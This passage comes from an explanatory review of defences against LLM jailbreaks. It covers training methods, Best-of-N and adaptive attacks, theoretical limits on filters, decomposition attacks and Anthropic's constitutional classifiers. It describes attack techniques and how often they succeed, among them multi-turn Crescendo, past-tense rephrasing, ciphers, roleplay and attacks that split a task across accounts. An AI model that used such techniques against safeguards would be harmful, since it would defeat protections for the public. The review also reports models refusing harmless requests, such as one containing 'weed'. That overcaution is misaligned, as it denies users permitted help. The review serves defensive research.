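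Stronger attacks soon overturned part of this result. Zou's team had attacked the model by directly adjusting the numbers that represent its input text, and succeeded 9.6% of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to this kind of attack. The attack requires access to the model's parameters, so it matters mainly for open-weight models.

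Attacks spread over several turns of conversation are a more practical threat. Zou's team claimed robustness only for single exchanges, and both Crescendo and human red-teamers later succeeded more than half the time against models with circuit breakers. These models included Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with related methods and had a 0% attack success rate on nine of Zou's ten tests.

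### Returning to refusal after a harmful start

Qi and colleagues trained a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. They used "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then a refusal. This training increased the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model at later tokens, as the shallow-alignment account predicts, and made attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer far less effective.

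The protection carried over only partly to new attacks. It didn't fix the vulnerability to changes in grammar, and Lyu and colleagues could still elicit harmful text by inserting a harmful passage partway through a refusal.

It may be possible to detect a harmful answer without retraining the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted markers into partly written answers, and these gave a much clearer signal of harm than the last token the model had written. Inserting a line break instead was far less effective. A system could insert the markers at intervals while the model writes and stop the model if they signal harm.

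### Consistency training

Models often refuse a plain harmful request but answer a disguised version of it. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the disguised version as it does to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected a model's refusals of plain harmful requests and trained it to give the same refusals when the requests came with roleplay, added text or a long list of harmless requests. Because the model supplies the refusals, developers don't have to write ideal answers, and the training data stay up to date with the model's current rules.

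On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model much less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two jailbreak test sets and two sets of these harmless requests, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. Another version of the method trained the model to have similar activations for plain and disguised requests. That model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time.

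Irpan's team expects that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, as developers normally do, would reduce the false positives. A more basic limit is that consistency training extends the model's existing behavior to disguised prompts, so a model that answers a harmful request when it is stated plainly would learn to answer the disguised version too.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed how the model learns from each pair of requests. The earlier method trains on refusals collected once, before training starts. "On-policy" training uses the answers that the model produces as it learns:

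1. Make two copies of the model, a student that will learn and a teacher that stays fixed.
2. Give the student the disguised request and let it write an answer.
3. Give the teacher the plain request and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer.
4. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeat with new answers.

The training signal for each token is

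log(student's probability, given the disguised request) − log(teacher's probability, given the plain request)

Suppose the student starts to help, using a token to which it gave a 60% probability and the teacher gave only 1%. The student's log probability (using natural logarithms) minus the teacher's is about 4.1, so training makes that token much less likely. If the student instead starts to refuse, with a token to which it gave 30% and the teacher gave 95%, the difference is about −1.2, and training makes the token more likely. Training therefore corrects the student's own mistakes instead of only having it copy refusals.

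Han's team trained three small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Both methods reduced the success rates of fixed jailbreaks from 32–38% to 0–4%. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, because earlier work had shown that defences often withstand fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones.

| Model | Adaptive attacks that succeeded after the earlier method | After on-policy training |
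|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | about 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | about 4% | 1% |

Without either defence, the attackers succeeded 97% of the time on average across the three models. The two methods resisted attacks about equally well on the third model, gpt-oss-20b. Han's team gives conflicting averages for the earlier method, but the results for individual models support an average of around 5%.

The methods differed most in how much of the model's ability they preserved. The earlier method reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to less than 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. On-policy training preserved much more of its ability, but needs more computation because the student model must keep generating new answers.

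This is among the best results for any training method under adaptive attack, though the tests were narrow. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed amount of training, and the new requests came from the same collection as the old ones. The method also assumes that the text around a request should make no difference to the model's response. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model refused to write a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. Refusing is sensible if the scene would work as a script for real fraud, but a screenwriter could reasonably consider it a false positive.

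### Reasoning over written rules

Ordinary safety training shows a model many examples of good behaviour and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the rules directly. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet to be safe. It gives the model a request and the relevant safety policy, and has it write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters the results.

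OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that scores answers against the same policies. In one example, o1 decoded a request written in a simple cipher, identified it in its reasoning as an attempt to trick the model, and refused. Reasoning before answering addresses mismatched generalization directly, because the model can translate an unfamiliar form of request into a familiar one before deciding whether to comply.

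OpenAI (2024) reported in its o1 system card that the model gave safe answers to 92% of a difficult set of requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. It also answered slightly more of the harmless requests in XSTest, 94% compared with 92.4%. Few methods improve both measures. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

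OpenAI tested o1 against known jailbreaks. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that these attacks had been designed for models without deliberative alignment, and predicted that new ones would target the reasoning. An older attack, rephrasing requests in the past tense, still worked well against o1-preview.

The benefits are less reliable when one model learns its reasoning from another. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by seven other models. The trained models learned to reason about the rules but kept some of their old unsafe behaviour. When a trained model gave a harmful answer to a request, it often answered the same request safely in more than half of eight attempts. Its activations during harmful answers were also closer to those of the model before training.

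Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose the safest of eight answers. This reduced attack success rates by around 30% on average, but it also lowered arithmetic scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. Poor teachers caused larger losses. For example, a student model with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its general performance after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

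Models that reason about rules can also refuse harmless requests. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to consult safety policies that refused one such request because it contained the word "weed".

### Does more reasoning help?

A reasoning model can use more computation on a request by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this alone made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. It usually did when the rules were unambiguous. For example, when the team hid instructions in arithmetic problems to make the models give wrong answers, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. Longer reasoning also helped against a fixed set of 35 jailbreaks.

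Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The last row of the table shows how often attacks that worked at another level of reasoning also worked at the level shown.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

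The most reasoning roughly doubled the work needed for a successful attack, but the red-teamers still succeeded at every level.

An automated attacker that revised its prompts got past the models within a few attempts, however long the models reasoned. Zaremba's team attributes this mostly to unclear rules, since the attacker removed the harmful purpose from a request and the models then gave information that OpenAI's policies might allow. That may be right, but the attack still succeeded if the information was detailed enough to be useful for the original purpose.

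Open-weight models have benefited less from longer reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped the models ignore prompt injections but barely changed how often they refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of those requests at every length.

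Long reasoning can even make a model less safe if users can read it. When Wu's team checked the reasoning for harmful content, the models' safety scores fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. Small risks add up over many tokens, as they do over repeated attempts. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real risks vary from token to token, but long visible reasoning can still reveal harmful content when the final answer is safe.

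Attackers can also manipulate how much a model reasons. Zaremba's team found a way to make o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, although a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Too much reasoning can also weaken refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a pilot test in which one open model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% with extended reasoning.

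These results are easier to reconcile if reasoning amplifies what a model has already learned. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most in models that were already robust, and that training on attacked data increased the benefit. Yamaguchi and colleagues had shown that a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. More reasoning should therefore help a model that has learned to look for harm, but it gives a poorly trained model more chances to find a justification for answering.

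### Judging the answer instead of the request

Attackers often succeed by hiding why they want something. OpenAI's o3, for instance, gave detailed calculations when asked neutrally about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 to deal with this. The model learns to answer fully, give only general information, or refuse and suggest alternatives, depending on what it can say safely.

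During reinforcement learning, one score measures how helpful an answer is and another how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose that a model considers four ways to answer a risky question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed help with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
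| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The last answer receives the highest reward. A model trained this way has less need to infer the user's intentions, although it should still refuse when a user states a plan to cause harm.

Yuan's team compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was more helpful, safer on questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's, and more often rated its answers as more helpful.

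When safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers were usually less dangerous. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable and had different training data, so safe completions may account for only part of that difference.

The main evaluation used about 9,000 prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it is a good test of false positives and everyday misuse but much weaker evidence about attackers who revise their prompts to get past the model. Safe completions should make the common tactic of hiding malicious intent less effective, but they don't by themselves help a model that fails to recognise dangerous content in its own answer.

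### How far training alone has come

Training has made jailbreaking harder. Attacks that once worked almost every time now often fail against well-trained models, so attackers need more attempts or must keep adapting. The best methods also work on prompts that weren't used in training. Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers stopped several kinds of attack that were absent from their training, and models given on-policy consistency training resisted attackers that learned from failed attempts.

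These methods tend to fail against attacks that differ more from the training examples. Circuit breakers worked well on single messages but badly in conversations, recovery training left models open to attacks at other positions in an answer, and o1-preview's reasoning didn't protect it from requests rephrased in the past tense. Many of these particular weaknesses have been fixed in newer models, but OpenAI still expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for GPT-6 Astra, despite the extra work on its refusals. Developers can expect training to block familiar attacks and some similar ones, but they can't yet rely on it to stop a new kind of attack.

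## Repeated attempts, adaptive attackers and limits in principle

A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000 can still fail against an attacker who asks a thousand times. Attackers can also study a defence and change their approach until something works. A low attack success rate in a fixed test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Several mathematical results also suggest that some failures will remain however well developers train and filter their models.

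### Many attempts at a small chance

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.001, that chance is about 1% after ten attempts, 10% after a hundred and 63% after a thousand. Making a model fail a tenth as often only forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts, which software can do overnight. To keep the chance below 1% over a thousand attempts, a developer would have to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

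The formula works only if every attempt has the same chance of success. Real requests differ widely, so the average success rate alone isn't enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests, and the model answers one of them 10% of the time and never answers the other 99. The average success rate is again 0.001, but after a thousand attempts at each request, the attacker has an answer to 1% of them instead of the 63% the formula gives.

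### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on a large scale in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their software sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, each time with small random changes to the text, such as its capitalization. Earlier refusals did not influence these changes. The software stopped when an automated grader flagged an answer as harmful, and people then checked the flagged answers.

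Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in ordinary text. With random changes to the requests, the rate rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The rate reached 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro within 10,000 attempts. A run of 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o cost $9 and drew harmful answers to 50% of the requests.

These rates rise much more slowly than they would if every request were equally easy. In that case, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5% and a rate of 99.5% after 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fits better:

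−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. For the curve through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two figures, b is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve the left-hand side. The curve gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. The team fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts on text models and used them to predict the success rates at 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

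Requests that were harder to jailbreak on one model tended to be harder on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Luck also mattered, since prompts that had worked once worked again only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the team sent them again. Random variation therefore rarely finds a dependable method that an attacker could reuse, such as a universal jailbreak.

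Repeated attempts also work better when the prompt changes. After 500 attempts, random changes to the prompt had succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as resending the same text. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a figure for N attempts is meaningful only if the prompt or the system's response varies between them. Repeatedly sending the same prompt to a model that always chooses its most likely token amounts to a single attempt.

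Repeated attempts also compound grading errors. If a grader mistakes 1% of refusals for successful jailbreaks, it will report a success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model refuses every time. This problem seems to have been modest when Nguyen and colleagues repeated unaltered requests to Llama 2. They read the answers informally and estimated a success rate of 42%, compared with 50% from the strict grader.

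Newer models resist fixed disguises much better than 2024 models did, but repeated attempts still help attackers. Against Claude Opus 4.6, Crescendo succeeded on almost four times as many requests with ten attempts as with one.

### The trap model

Biroli explains these curves with a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a valley and escapes only by a chance jump. The higher the barrier around the valley, the less likely the jump. The chance of a harmful answer to one version of a request is

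p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is a second barrier that changes randomly with each rewording, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. Averaging p over many rewordings gives each request an effective barrier E and an average success chance of e^(−E).

Suppose that a test has three requests with different barriers:

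| Effective barrier | Success in 1 attempt | Within 100 attempts | Within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 8.7% | almost 100% |
| 11 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 15.4% |
| Average | 1.7% | 36.1% | 71.8% |

Attacks succeed on the easiest request almost immediately, so any later rise in the average success rate must come from the two harder ones. If all three requests had the average 1.7% chance of success per attempt, the success rate within 100 attempts would be 82%.

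Biroli disputes that attack success follows a fixed power law. In the trap model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate, so extrapolating a fixed power law from a small test makes a model look safer than it is. This agrees with the earlier study, in which Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final attack success rates.

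The best evidence for the trap model is its predictions for two small Qwen models. Biroli fitted it to at most 100 variations of each request, then predicted the share of requests for which every attempt would still have failed after up to 10,000 variations. These predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which assumes a different spread of success rates and leads to an exact power law, was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

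The absolute success rates in this work are much less reliable than the shape of the curve. In a human audit of one model's answers, only 14% of those flagged by the main grader were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter grader. The predictions held up with both graders. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The theory covers only random variation, so it can't predict how often an attacker who learns from refusals will succeed.

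The theory implies that, of two models with the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more will fail sooner on requests with low barriers but withstand an enormous number of attempts on a few others. This variation helps defenders if the most dangerous requests have the highest barriers, which supports the companies' decision to concentrate their defences on subjects such as biological weapons.

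### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Those papers had tested the defences against either a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose automated attacks that were not adapted to how the defence worked.

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. An adaptive attack repeatedly generates inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, and revises the best ones. In some tests the team trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and in others a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

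Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The others target prompt injections.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
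| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The remaining two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also failed, although the team measured attack success differently for them. The success rate of fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

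The success rate of attacks on circuit breakers depends heavily on the attacker. It averaged 3.8% in the original tests, but reached 52% with up to 10,000 random variations, 54% with Crescendo and 100% with an attacker trained against the defence. The tests used different requests and budgets, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The conditions favoured the attackers. When the software attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service would normally keep private. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Most of the filters were small text classifiers, so the results don't directly predict how the newer classifiers around leading models would perform.

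On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. This shows that a defence can withstand an automated test and still have weaknesses that people can find. It doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the automated search, because hundreds of people competing for prizes put in much more effort than one search.

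A test can prove that a defence is broken, but it can't prove that nobody will break it. A reported attack success rate of 0% means that particular attackers failed with the knowledge, feedback and attempts they had. This is strong evidence that the defence is hard to break if the attackers knew how it worked and could redesign their methods after failing, but weak evidence if they replayed old prompts, especially ones the developer had used in training.

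### Behaviours that are rare but possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training could ever remove these weaknesses. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

The weight α is the bad source's share before the model reads a prompt. The proof assumes that α is above zero and that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two sources differ enough that each sentence typical of the bad source raises that source's log-odds by at least β on average.

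Under these assumptions, a prompt exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

where ε is the remaining difference in behaviour. Suppose that β is 5, ε is 0.1 and α is one in a billion. The prompt then needs about five sentences. If training made the bad source another billion times rarer, the attacker would need only about four more. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same weakness.

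The team tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, using personality traits such as agreeableness. Prompts of about three sentences were enough to change the model's behaviour, roughly as the theory predicted. However, the prompts came from a copy of the model that the team had retrained to behave badly, and attackers can't retrain a closed commercial model so freely. Making a model disagreeable is also easier than getting accurate instructions for a weapon from it.

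The theorem's assumption that the bad source stays bad may not hold in a well-trained model. If a model learns to refuse even after a long run of harmful text, no part of the mixture stays bad for every prompt. Training may be able to achieve this at least partly, since fine-tuning flattened the many-shot curve on several test sets. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt.

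The assumption that α is above zero is much safer. Kapoor and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the harmful probability, and found it above zero in all four of their models, with averages from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. They followed at most two likely tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 openings per request. A request with a harmful probability of 0.2 takes five attempts on average to get a harmful answer, while one with 0.002 takes five hundred.

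The measure also predicted real failures. Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 requests with 18 jailbreaks and sampled 100 new answers to each combination. Combinations with a higher measured probability of harmful answers tended to produce more of them, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 across models.

These measurements cover only a few tokens from small models, so they don't prove that some harmful probability must remain. Llama's figure suggests that developers can make it very low for plain requests. With the most effective of the 18 jailbreaks, Llama's harmful probability rose only to 0.144, far below the figures for the other three models.

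### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

An attacker may be able to complete a harmful task using only harmless answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes "mosaic prompts", in which a user requests harmless parts of a harmful task in separate conversations and then assembles them. The paper's example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some of its components, such as file encryption, are also common in legitimate software, so a filter that checks each conversation separately has no basis for blocking requests for them.

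Better classification of single requests can't solve this problem, because each part is harmless on its own. But the attack requires the user to know which parts to request and how they fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that many users won't. Those who do may gain little from the model.

Another AI system can supply some of that knowledge. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a weaker model divided each task, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. This helped with misuse more than asking directly, although the gain was smaller for cyber questions than for biology questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the idea to agents, using a model to split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts each. Refusal rates are a poor measure of such attacks, so *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) had four AI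 judges compare how much practical help the reassembled answers gave.

A provider that monitors many requests together could notice the parts accumulating, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three strangers who each ask for one part with one person who uses three accounts to ask for the same three parts. It proves that no rule based only on the requests and the visible accounts can tell these two cases apart.

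The team then tested ten blocking policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. No policy reliably stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of those harmless requests or 0.5% of unrelated ones. The proof does not apply if the provider has other evidence of who is behind each account. Making new accounts expensive would also limit the attack.

### Filters that know less than the model

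Glukhov and colleagues also prove two limits on filters. The first uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. So no filter can identify every harmful program without ever making a mistake. But the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and a real filter can block programs it cannot classify with confidence. Antivirus software is useful despite the same difficulty.

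The second limit applies to a filter that reads only the model's answers. If the model can write in any reversible code the user chooses, any innocent-looking answer might be harmful text in disguise, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything. Glukhov and colleagues note that this proof doesn't cover a filter that also reads the user's input.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that run much faster than the model they protect in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, to get 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get the same result with two squarings. Real puzzles use primes too large for the solver to find and require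 a vast number of squarings, which the solver must do one after another.

If such puzzles exist, there can be a model that follows instructions hidden behind one, in a prompt that looks ordinary to any much faster filter. Only the model has time to solve the puzzle. Wei and colleagues had argued informally that a safeguard must be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, and this result makes their argument precise.

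The theorem proves only that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited other weaknesses that once seemed theoretical. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea to filters in commercial use.

The result about prompts also does not rule out a second filter catching the harmful answer. Ball and colleagues prove that filters on answers can fail too, even when they are more powerful than the model, but only where harm itself is extremely hard to recognise. That could be true of a complicated business plan with hidden effects, but is much less likely for plain instructions for making a known poison. The proofs do not cover filters that read the model's activations.

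### Cost instead of impossibility

Security engineers usually aim to make an attack impractical rather than impossible. An attacker could eventually guess an encryption key, but a good key has so many possible values that the search would take far too long. Nasr and colleagues accept this standard, but they don't consider a defence secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend controlling access and monitoring users instead of relying on a perfect filter.

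By this standard, a small chance of failure can be acceptable if exploiting it takes more resources than the attacker has. A lower failure rate hinders some attacks more than others. If training makes harmful answers 1,000 times rarer, an attacker who relies on repetition needs about 1,000 times as many attempts. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, making the bad source 1,000 times rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only about one and a half sentences when β is 5. If an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless requests, stronger refusals don't make the attack harder unless the model also starts refusing ordinary users.

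A provider can also make jailbreaking harder by limiting attempts. If p is 0.001 and the provider closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, each account has about a 2% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to open another account.

Making jailbreaks harder to find protects least against universal jailbreaks, because one skilled person can find one and share it with people who could never have found it themselves. The defence then also depends on how quickly the provider notices and blocks the jailbreak. AISI's experts needed seven hours to break a well-defended model, which would deter many novices, but a well-funded group could easily afford that much expert time.

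## Classifiers that check requests, answers and internal signals

A company can make jailbreaks harder to find by running a separate classifier alongside its main model. An attacker then needs a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of the model and also gets past the classifier. The first such classifiers used only text. Several newer ones also use the model's activations, so constant checking takes much less compute.

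### Why a separate checker helps

A classifier only has to label text as allowed or harmful, so an attacker has fewer competing objectives to exploit than in a chat model. Its developer can retrain it soon after someone finds a new attack, without risking side effects on the main model. It may also fail on different inputs from the model it protects.

The value of that last advantage depends on how much the failures overlap. The share of attacks that get past two layers is

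P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of 1,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, the second layer misses 10 of the 100 attacks that got past the first, and 1% of all attacks succeed. If the second layer misses half of those 100, 5% succeed. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% succeed, and the second layer stops nothing that the first missed.

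A classifier and the model it protects often fail on the same prompts. Developers tend to build the classifier from the same family of models, so the same disguises may be unfamiliar to both. Karne found that classifiers tended to miss the same indirect requests that Gemma answered. Attackers increase the overlap because they keep searching until they find a prompt that passes every layer.

Layers can still add a lot of protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a sample of prompts from people who had tried to jailbreak a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the prompts succeeded. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training made little difference, since only about 16% of the prompts worked on a model without it. To avoid the safeguards, many red-teamers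 had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

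A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for the categories on both lists. Sharma's team then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless requests from contractors to limit false positives. This process addresses mismatched generalization by producing harmful examples in many languages and formats. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the list and generates new examples.

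The input classifier blocks harmful requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier could miss a harmful answer written in code. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

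In the main test of a prototype, 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. In none of their 113 reports did the model answer all ten questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would. The most successful participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to six questions, across several reports. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software bug that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

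Sharma and colleagues used that best result to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a long project, assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project needed detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting them would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because the steps in a real project aren't independent and an attacker can retry each one.

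The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service. So Sharma's team built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, with more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. They tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks, after removing those that failed even against a model without safety training. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers.

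The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic reports was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.7%, so part of the fall from 44% came from covering fewer subjects.

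The low refusal rate and the 3,000 hours of red-teaming therefore come from different systems. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking classifiers for chemical weapons, trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, roleplay and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

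The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers against new attacks. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak with a few thousand hours of public effort.

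### Judging an answer together with its request

Attackers learned to exploit the first system's separate checks. If a request made cooking ingredients stand for chemicals, the answer would look harmless to a classifier that checked it without the request. Attackers could also split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a long text for the main model to reassemble. Anthropic found that such disguises could reduce a model's accuracy on difficult science questions, in the worst case from 74% to 32%, though some reduced it much less.

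In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The proof by Glukhov and colleagues about filters that read only answers therefore doesn't apply to it. Human red-teamers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as before, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation than the two it replaced.

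The team offset the extra computation by checking traffic in stages. A small classifier read all of it and passed about 10% to a stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage led only to a second check, so the small classifier could flag too much without users noticing.

### Probes as a first check

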